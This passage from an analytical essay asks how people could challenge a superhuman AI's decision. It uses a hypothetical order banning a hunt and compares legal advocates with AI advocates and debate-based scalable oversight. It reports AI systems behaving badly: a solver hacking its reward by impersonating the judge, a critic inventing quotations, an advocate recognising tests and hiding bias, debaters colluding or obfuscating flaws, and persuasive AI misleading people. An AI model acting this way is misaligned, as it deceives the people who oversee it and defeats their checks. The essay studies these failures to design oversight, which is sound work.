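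Courts do not require a gist in every case. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* reports a recent case in which police seized a solicitor's phone at a port. The judge held that the gist requirement applies either in full or not at all, and that it did not apply to the seizure, which imposed no legal obligations on the solicitor. It does apply to detention and to freezing someone's assets. An order that permanently forbids a people to hunt looks closer to detention or an asset freeze than to the seizure of a phone.

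### What special advocates think of the system

Some of the strongest criticism of these closed proceedings has come from the advocates themselves. In 2012, ministers wanted to extend the procedure to ordinary civil claims. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012), special advocates objected that the draft law would require a judge to allow a secret hearing whenever disclosure would damage national security, even if the existing rules allowed a fair trial.

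Parliament passed the law in 2013 and required a review after five years, but the government did not commission one until February 2021, when it appointed Ouseley, a retired judge. In *Secret Justice* (2021), on the UK Human Rights Blog, a special advocate introduced a joint submission by 33 special advocates and said they had met objections to discussing the procedures in public. According to a later post on the same blog, *Secret Justice* (2024), the submission described serious flaws, many of them long-standing.

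The Law Gazette reported that 25 special advocates told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would take no new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. The government said it was acting on 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, but critics thought some of these promises only declared an intent. In *Washed-up*, the special advocate McCullough (2024) wrote that he would return only once the government had implemented the review. The UK government maintains that the procedure properly balances open justice against national security.

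A court can also have its own lawyer argue for people it excludes. In September 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) heard a dispute between the government, Apple and a group of campaigners over whether the government had to say publicly if it had given Apple a particular kind of surveillance notice. The tribunal excluded the campaigners from one part of the hearing, and both Apple and the campaigners from another. Its own counsel argued in the interests of those who were absent. A tribunal could do the same for the hunters, who then wouldn't have to find or pay an advocate.

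### Representing someone who cannot decide

An independent mental capacity advocate represents a person who cannot make an important decision, such as one about serious medical treatment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the advocate should, as far as practicable, be independent of whoever will be responsible for the decision. According to the UK government's *Making decisions* guide, the health service and local authorities in England and Wales must make sure advocates are available.

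The advocate first finds out about the client. According to SCIE's *What do IMCAs do and who should get an IMCA?*, a guide from a British social care institute, this includes interviewing her (in private if possible), examining her health and care records, and asking other people about her wishes and beliefs. The Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2005) add that the advocate should find out what the options are and seek a second medical opinion if necessary.

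Trix's *The Independent Mental Capacity Advocate*, a manual for care staff, points out that decision-makers must consider what the advocate tells them. If the advocate still disagrees with the decision, *The Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Independent Mental Capacity Advocates) (General) Regulations 2006* give him the same rights to challenge it as someone who cares for the client or takes an interest in her welfare. He can also dispute the finding that she lacks capacity. Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a factsheet for doctors, advises them to discuss the disagreement first. If that fails, the advocate may make a formal complaint or, in more urgent cases, go to the Court of Protection, which rules on the affairs of people who lack capacity.

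We can't tell from these formal powers alone how often advocates use them, or how often hospitals change their decisions as a result. But the powers show a sensible way to divide the work. The advocate deals with the medicine and the law, while the client's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values guide what the advocate argues for. The client can contribute these without understanding the treatment. The hunters could likewise say what the hunt means to them and leave somebody else to examine the system's reasoning.

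### Where the comparison fails

In both British arrangements, some human being can follow the case:

| Client and advocate | Can the client see the case? | Can the client follow it? | Can the advocate follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect and special advocate | In part | Yes, if allowed to see it | Yes |
| Patient and mental capacity advocate | Usually | Not well enough to decide | Yes |
| Hunters and human advocate | Yes, if the states publish it | No | No |
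| Hunters and AI advocate | Yes, if the states publish it | No | Perhaps |

If a mental capacity advocate doubts a surgeon's opinion, they can ask another surgeon. A special advocate who finds a contradiction in the secret evidence can explain it to the judge, who will understand it as well as the advocate does. The hunters' human advocate could ask only another AI, and if that AI found a flaw, the tribunal might not understand it.

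But the hunters would have one advantage over AF. The rule against talking to the client exists to protect secrets, so if the states publish the whole record, the advocate can go back to the hunters with questions as often as necessary.

### What an AI advocate would do

An AI advocate is an AI system that examines a decision and argues against it on behalf of an affected person. Here it would first read all four million steps of the system's reasoning and look for steps that are both doubtful and important to the result. Suppose it finds that the order assumes the hunters could still hold their yearly gathering without the hunt. It asks them, in their own language, whether this is true. They explain that the scattered families can make the journey only because the hunt feeds them on the way. The advocate then asks the tribunal to correct the assumption and see whether the order changes.

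The hunters understood one question and answered it, and the tribunal only has to understand their answer. Most of the work was finding that question among four million steps and translating it.

Even a very careful reader would have difficulty finding the one real flaw. If the advocate wrongly objected to only one sound step in 10,000, it would still raise 400 false alarms over the whole record, and a tribunal that heard them all might never reach the flaw. The advocate would therefore have to rank its objections, starting with those that people can check quickly and that would change the order if correct.

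The advocate would also need to be able to follow the system's reasoning. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a sudoku, so the advocate might manage with less ability than the system. It is unclear whether checking is also easier for an argument about what animals are owed.

### Appeals and public decisions today

People can already try something similar in ordinary disputes by giving a chatbot the letter rejecting their insurance claim or benefit application and asking it to draft an appeal. People who take this trouble may have stronger cases to begin with, so the success rate of their appeals would not be enough to show that the chatbot helped. A better test would offer help to a randomly chosen half of a group of claimants and compare the results. Even if the help proved very effective, the hunters would learn little about the hardest part of their case, because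 the official who reads a benefit appeal can understand the argument.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes using AI to make American government easier to scrutinise. He argues that agencies need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but that this expertise makes them hard for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. The law has responded by requiring records and reasons, which have become hard to read. Changing one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took the government three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments and produce a 200-page preamble.

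Caputo thinks AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion, and let outsiders question a large record cheaply. He also wants new rules for agencies' own use of AI, of which they reported 3,611 cases in their 2025 inventory. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. They would have to follow a proper procedure before making an update that amounted to changing the rule a system applied. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

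The hunters could use the dossier to find out which version of the system made the order, and demand a fresh decision if the states later changed the system. Caputo also distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. An AI advocate might be unable to explain the order but still find out which official approved the extrapolation base. But under his rule on audits, a favourable report on the system would count against the hunters, so it would matter greatly to them who wrote it.

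He thinks current AI could support the basic parts of his scheme, although each use would need testing, monitoring and legal safeguards. The hunters would most need AI to verify the substance of a decision, but he considers this use more speculative.

### Whose side is the advocate on?

The states might pay for the hunters' advocate, and the company that built the system might have built the advocate too. The advocate could then overlook flaws that would embarrass the states or the company. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could tilt contests by deciding which positions it will argue for.

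Special advocates face a similar suspicion, because a government law officer appointed those in the cases that went to the European Court. Yet special advocates have criticised the government in public, and 25 of them refused to take new cases. They have professional reputations and other work, and they can quit. But a company could retrain an AI advocate that became troublesome, and the hunters might never know.

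It would help if the hunters could choose between advocates from competing suppliers, paid from a fund that the states financed but did not control. The tribunal could also test the advocates by planting 40 errors in old records, 20 embarrassing to the states and 20 harmless. Suppose an advocate finds 18 of the harmless errors but only 9 of the embarrassing ones. If the two kinds were equally hard to find, a gap at least that large in the states' favour would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. A disloyal advocate could pass the test if it recognised it, so the tribunal would do better to hide the planted errors in records from real cases.

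A loyal advocate would also need to know whether to represent what the hunters say they want or what they would want if they were wiser. If it chose the second, it might conclude that they would accept the order, and stop arguing. Their own advocate would then be giving them the reply they had faced before, that their better selves had already rejected their objection. The advocate should therefore argue for what the hunters say they want, as a lawyer does for a client whose case she thinks is wrong. It can tell them in private that they are likely to lose.

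### Shared blind spots

Even a perfectly loyal advocate could miss an error because it would have made the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different language models' mistakes are.

Goel and colleagues refined an older measure of similarity that allows for chance agreement. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, the older measure puts their similarity at (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. The refined version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

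Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to thousands of hard questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate model in another family. An AI advocate with the same bias would too readily accept answers from a system that resembled it.

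Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The models they tested are now outdated, so the size of the effect may have changed. But if the trend continued, the advocates best able to follow a superhuman system would also be the most likely to share its errors.

Adding advocates does not solve this. Suppose the system makes 100 wrong orders, and each advocate finds 80% of the errors outside the blind spots it shares with the system. Each advocate misses the other 20% independently of the other advocates.

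| Errors in shared blind spots | Found by one advocate | Found by two | Found by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Half | 40 | 48 | 50 |

If ten advocates share the system's blind spots, and half of its errors fall there, together they find fewer errors than one advocate with none of those blind spots. The tribunal might take their unanimous approval of an order as strong evidence that the order was right, even though all ten were bound to miss the same mistakes.

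The obvious remedy is to choose advocates that differ from the system, even if they are somewhat less able. Another experiment by Goel and colleagues lends this some support, because stronger models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two made different mistakes. The tribunal could measure how similar each candidate is to the system before appointing one, but it would need questions with known answers. The hunters may also know things about the hunt that neither machine has learned, so an advocate that questions them closely is less likely to repeat the system's errors.

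### An advocate that talks its client round

The advocate will also advise the hunters on whether to bring a challenge, and they may find its advice hard to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

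| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

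People were poor at noticing when a persuader misled them. Their sense that it had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A hunter could feel well informed after talking with her advocate and still have come to believe several false claims.

If the advocate wrongly talked her out of a challenge, perhaps nobody else would ever review the mistake. If the advocate talked her into a hopeless one, the tribunal would at least examine the case, but she could lose months of work and feel cheated when it rejected an objection she had been sure of. A supplier that earned a fee for each appeal would have a motive to encourage them.

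The experiments may exaggerate the danger. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an advocate could be instructed to set out the options. The AI also had a somewhat smaller advantage with people who knew more about the issue, and the hunters know a great deal about hunting. But the advocate would be advising them on whether their legal case is any good, which they know much less about.

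In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. As a precaution, the hunters could set similar limits on their advocate's advice, but it would still be as persuasive as an elite debater and might have to leave out things they needed to know.

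A waiting period might help too. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not measure how quickly it faded, so a hunter with a 30-day deadline cannot assume it would wear off in time. It would be safer to lodge her challenge automatically and let her withdraw it after discussing it with people she trusts. She could also hear from a second AI that argued for the opposite course, though debate between AIs raises the question of whether hearing both sides leads people to the right answer.

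### Trusting an advocate nobody can check

The hunters could not check the advocate's reasoning any better than the system's. They could ask another AI to check the advocate, but they would then need a reason to trust that one.

This regress does no harm when the advocate leads people to something they can check themselves. A farmer doesn't need to know how his dog smells truffles, because he can dig where it scratches. If the advocate reports that the system counted 900 animals, the hunters can look at the figure and at their own catch. They can do this whether or not the advocate is loyal, and without knowing how it found the number, so a bad advocate can at worst waste people's time with objections of this kind.

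An advocate that reports no flaw is harder to judge because it gives the hunters nothing specific to check, just as the farmer doesn't dig where the dog walks past. A disloyal or incompetent advocate would do most of its damage by telling the hunters that it had found no flaw. The tribunal could guard against this by planting errors in the advocate's copy of the record and counting how many it found. If it found 19 out of 20, the hunters would have some reason to accept that few similar errors remained. But people can plant only errors that they understand, so the test would not show whether the advocate could find errors that they don't.

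The regress becomes a serious problem when the advocate objects to a step and nobody can understand the objection. The tribunal would then face incompatible claims from two machines and have no way to judge between their arguments. Asking more AIs would help only if people had reasons they could check for trusting at least some of them, and if the AIs did not all miss the same errors.

The tribunal might still treat such an objection as evidence, as it could with a hunter who gave no reason. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, and in tests the advocate objected to 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, an objection would raise the chance that a decision is wrong to about 15%, which might justify a closer look or a delay. But testing the advocate requires decisions whose right answers are known, and these are scarce when the dispute is about how much weight to give the animals'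 suffering.

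## Can debate between AIs let a weaker judge decide?

AI developers also have to judge work that they may be unable to follow. To train an AI, they need to know which of its answers are good, and this gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AIs use to supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Someone challenging a superhuman AI's decision has the same need, because they too must find faults in the work of a more capable party.

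In debate, the scalable oversight method that most resembles a court hearing, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, hopes that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the argument for it will have been reduced to something a human fully understood. That would help the tribunal when the system and the hunters' AI advocate contradict each other about a step that nobody else can follow.

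### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping its opponent.

In one of their examples, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening too early could choose wrongly, so the debate continues until one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

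The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about holidays, and a debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii has admitted that Alaska was a bad answer. If both debaters are strong, that one line can still be good evidence about the arguments they didn't make, because each attacks where it expects to do the most damage. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. She can't evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

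### One claim about the herd

Suppose the system says the hunt must stop because it would wipe out the herd within 16 years, and the hunters' advocate disputes that forecast. The tribunal cannot check the whole forecast, but Irving and colleagues describe a way to narrow the dispute. The system states how many animals will be left halfway through the period. If the advocate accepts that number, the mistake must be in the second half. If not, there is a mistake in the first half. They then divide the disputed half in the same way.

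| Years in dispute | Herd at the start | System's figure for the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 800 | 0 |
| 8 | 800 | 594 |
| 4 | 800 | 725 |
| 2 | 800 | 768 |
| 1 | 800 | 785 |

The two sides now disagree only about whether a herd of 800 will shrink to 785 in one year. The system explains that births will exceed natural deaths by 120, that hunters will kill 90 animals, and that 45 calves will starve because the hunters killed their mothers. The advocate accepts the first two figures but disputes the third, because the hunters have told it that they kill only males.

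The tribunal can ask to see the skulls from last year's hunt and have a biologist sort them by sex. If all 90 are male, no calves starve, the herd grows to 830, and the forecast fails because the same error affects every year of it. If half are female, the advocate loses. Either way, the tribunal doesn't need to examine the other 15 years.

Halving saves more work on longer arguments. It would take only 22 rounds to get from four million steps to one, provided the system could state what it had established at each halfway point in a form the advocate could dispute. But the tribunal checks only what the debaters disagree about, so it will miss an error in the figure of 120 if both accept it, perhaps because they are similar models with the same blind spot.

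Chance causes another problem. Suppose each winter has a one in four chance of being harsh. The system could describe a future with 16 harsh winters in a row, and the advocate could not call any single winter implausible, although the chance of all 16 being harsh is about one in four billion. Here the advocate could win by counting the harsh winters, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a count that would expose the problem.

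*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that can deal with chance, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out one version step by step. In the herd example, the system would state the probability of a harsh winter, and each side would supply a random number. The two numbers together would determine the weather assumed in the debate, so neither side could choose it. If the advocate thought the stated probability was wrong, it could stop the debate, and the judge would test only that probability.

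### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computational complexity, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They imagine a judge with only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. What the judge can decide depends on the help available:

| Help | What the judge can decide | Name of the class |
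|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer directly | P |
| One AI that offers a proof | Questions whose answers the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku | NP |
| Two AIs that debate for a polynomial number of turns | Questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

The last result follows from the structure of a debate. With perfect play, the first debater wins if it can make a statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with it. Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of this kind.

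One such problem is counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. The judge could never count them, but a debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for at least one half of the range. The opponent points out which half, and the debaters keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

The long chess endings show how debate could work even when nobody understands the reasoning. Suppose a program reports that White can force a win in 500 moves, and an equally strong program defends as Black. If Black is checkmated, a spectator who knows only the rules has good evidence that the report was true, although she doesn't know why the moves work.

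Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because they assume perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Whether real debates work depends on the researchers' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think should be tested in each setting. The claim is least likely to hold when one debater is much stronger, since the stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. In training, developers can match the debaters by using two copies of the same model, but a right of challenge would put the hunters' advocate against a superhuman system.

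Human judges may also fail. Irving and colleagues worry that people will believe whatever fits their existing opinions, or will lose track of a debate 100 statements long even if they can check each statement. They also ask whether people can reliably check statements containing words they don't understand. A judge who has never heard of a mathematical object can still reject a claim that there are two of it if the debaters agree there is exactly one. But a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and its opponent might miss the flaw. Some arguments also depend on concepts that people cannot reduce to mechanical rules. Debate can shorten a long argument, but this helps only if the judge can check the final step.

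### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. The researcher Beth Barnes and her colleagues encountered this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their 2020 post, dishonest debaters could often make "obfuscated arguments", which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

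The standard example again uses prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that some huge number is prime, although this test shows it isn't. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both sides know that at least one of these claims is false. But to show which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time if the number is the product of two large enough primes. If the honest debater picks a range at random, its opponent splits that range into ten more. After seven rounds of random picks, the honest debater would expose a single hidden flaw in about one debate in ten million.

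The hunters' advocate could have the same trouble. If most earlier forecasts made by the system's method had failed, the advocate would have good reason to think the new one was wrong too, but it might not find the mistake among thousands of plausible steps. The tribunal then has no good rule to follow. If it accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, the system can win with a false argument by making it complicated enough. If it rejects an argument whenever the advocate says there is a flaw somewhere, the advocate can block any long argument, even a sound one.

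In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the debater to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. An honest debater then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

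### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the critic never has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. They first presented the game in 2025, and have since corrected an error in the main theorem. It works as follows:

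1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim down into a few subclaims that settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the difference and loses points for having got it wrong.
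5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two sides repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a human judges the remaining small claim, and the players score by comparing the estimator's probability with that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the original claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has to point to a subclaim about which the estimator is badly wrong. Whichever it picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimator will be off by at most one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

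For an honest prover to be sure of a reward, three conditions must hold:

- Whichever answer is right, it must have a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time with the help of human judgements. The prover must be able to break this proof down, level by level, into claims that people can judge. The number of subclaims at each split must not grow with the size of the question.
- A single prover must be able to answer every subclaim in the breakdown correctly, for all but a share γ of the questions, where γ is less than one half.
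- The breakdown must be stable, again for all but a share γ of the questions. This means that if each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. This must hold at every split the debate might reach.

With d levels of splitting, the honest prover then earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on all but a share 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does. The limit on a dishonest prover's score doesn't require the second and third conditions. For any prover that is right on a share p of the questions, there is an estimator that limits its average score to at most p/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. Honest and accurate provers therefore score more.

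Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with medical research. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion survives scattered mistakes, because a quarter of the positive studies would have to be overturned before the majority changed. This gives a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a single mistake overturns it, and ρ is 10. The game rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones, because it provides no way to distinguish them from false ones.

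The conditions are demanding. Suppose the system breaks down four million steps into tens, which takes seven levels, and ρ is 4. The theorem then guarantees right answers to more than 95% of questions after successful training only if the second and third conditions each fail for no more than about 1.5 questions in ten million. Lower reliability might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

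Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but nobody could run their procedure for constructing it, because it requires knowing the right answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, which suits developers, who can tolerate some wrong verdicts during training, better than the hunters, who have only one case.

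If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the game places the burden of proof on the prover. The tribunal should therefore make the system the prover, so that the order fails if it rests on a delicate argument nobody can check. If the hunters' advocate instead had to prove the hunt harmless, the same rule would work against the hunters.

### What happened when people judged debates

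Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading questions. Debate worked better in a 2023 experiment by Michael and others, in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Khan and others (2024) also used a hidden text, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, particularly when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and others (2024) tested debate without a hidden text and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

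The hidden text matters because a debater can sometimes prove its point by quoting it. Such a debate is more like the dispute about the skulls than a dispute in which both sides can see the reasoning but only one understands it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One was whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. All participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

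| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| After a debate and a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements were statistically significant for people who judged debates alone and for both kinds of vote. Discussion added nothing to what people had gained from the debate. A tribunal might therefore do better if its members voted separately instead of talking until they agreed.

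These gains are smaller than they look, because people who judged alone were right less than 50% of the time. If they had abandoned their false beliefs and guessed, they would have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some further support, since debate made human judges 6.9% more accurate about factual claims on COVID-19 and consultancy did not help.

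Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority. In panels of different models, mistaken minorities gave up their answers more often. If the states wanted to save money by replacing human judges with AIs, they would at least need to use panels of different models.

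*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the comparison with consultancy. In practice, people can simply ask an AI what it thinks, and a good model will usually give the right answer. In the paper's two studies, giving human judges extra help did not improve on letting them consult the model freely. The paper says there was no known published test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten this alternative with human judges and a modern frontier model.

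The objection is serious for the hunters' tribunal because it would be reviewing a system that is usually right. Suppose 100 of the system's 10,000 orders are wrong and people challenge all 10,000. Judges who are right 65% of the time, roughly the best result in the table, would uphold 65 sound challenges and 3,465 unsound ones. A successful challenge would therefore raise the chance that an order was wrong only from 1% to 1.8%. To justify cancelling the order on this evidence alone, that chance would have to exceed 50%, which would require judges who are right more than 99% of the time. Judges might be that accurate when a debate ends in evidence they can check themselves, such as a pile of skulls, but no experiment suggests that they would be after reading 600 words about an unfamiliar science.

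### Training an AI to find faults

The debaters in those experiments were not trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues had intended debaters to be. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, and its verdicts determined whether the solver and the critic won or lost. For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

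The solver without a critic learned to fool the judge by writing remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained with an answer key. The gain from adding a critic was small, but accuracy also lasted, whereas it declined without one.

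The critic also learned some bad habits. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge preferred long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which left less room to explain subtle errors. They told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble because it gained nothing by agreeing. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable, although the replies were also aggressive.

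A developer could accept such a critic as long as the solver improved. The hunters would be worse off, because an advocate that invents quotations might lose them the tribunal's trust. They would need an advocate that could admit it had found nothing. But Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side the truth was on.

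The critic must also know more than the judge about the question. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Larger gaps in ability

None of these experiments involved an AI far beyond human understanding. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the AI grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight. In one, the overseer judged a debate, and in another it looked for sabotage hidden in a program. They rated each model in each role using the Elo system from chess, and compared these ratings with the model's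 general ability. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11.

In debates about general knowledge, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge might cope with very capable debaters. The result did not hold for every set of questions, and on one set more capable judges did hardly any better.

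Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if developers used a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every link has to hold, so a chain of five links that each hold 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the following chances of success:

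| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for larger gaps. Debate did best, but it would still fail almost half the time. A value settlement would bind everyone even if oversight had failed. These figures come from simple games between outdated models, so they are weak evidence about people judging a superhuman AI. Engels and colleagues also assume that an overseer below some minimum ability gains nothing from small improvements, and nobody knows whether human judges would be above that minimum. They also assume that both debaters really try to win, whereas advanced AIs might work together to deceive the judge.

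### What a right of challenge would add

A developer could use debate to train the system without anyone debating the order against the hunt. Irving and colleagues note that a trained AI can state its answer without a debate. To save time, they would also have a model that predicts human verdicts judge most of the training debates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes debate as a game between two AIs with "the human as passive judge", but the hunters would not even be judges.

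A right of challenge would have to let the people bound by a decision start a debate about it. They should also choose the claim to be debated, since the system could otherwise pick one it was sure to defend successfully. The hunters would want to debate whether the hunt will wipe out the herd, while the system might choose to debate whether its forecast was reasonable given what it knew. Unlimited demands for debate would overwhelm the tribunal, so it might allow each affected group one debate at public expense, and another if the first exposed a real mistake.

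Choosing an opponent for the system involves a tradeoff between strength and independence. A copy of the system would match its strength but would probably share its blind spots and might collude with it. An advocate from another supplier would be more independent but might be too weak to refute the system's lies. The tribunal could hold one debate with each and investigate any fault that either found.

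The advocate may also need much more computing power than the system uses to make its case. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimator's work. This limit grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per split, so ten subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. An estimator might need far less in practice, but if it needed anything close to the limit, the hunters could not pay for it and the states would have to.

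The states should not be able to appoint or dismiss the judges on their own. The hunters could choose one judge, the states another, and those two could choose a third, as parties often do in commercial arbitration. If time allowed, a second panel could hear the same dispute with the debaters speaking in the opposite order, which Irving and colleagues suggest to cancel any advantage from going first. Cancelling that advantage matters more in a challenge than in training, where later verdicts can outweigh mistaken ones.

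The system should have to commit to a claim before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues tested this in a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge, another program, saw only six pixels, which the debaters selected. It sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time when the dishonest one could change its answer.

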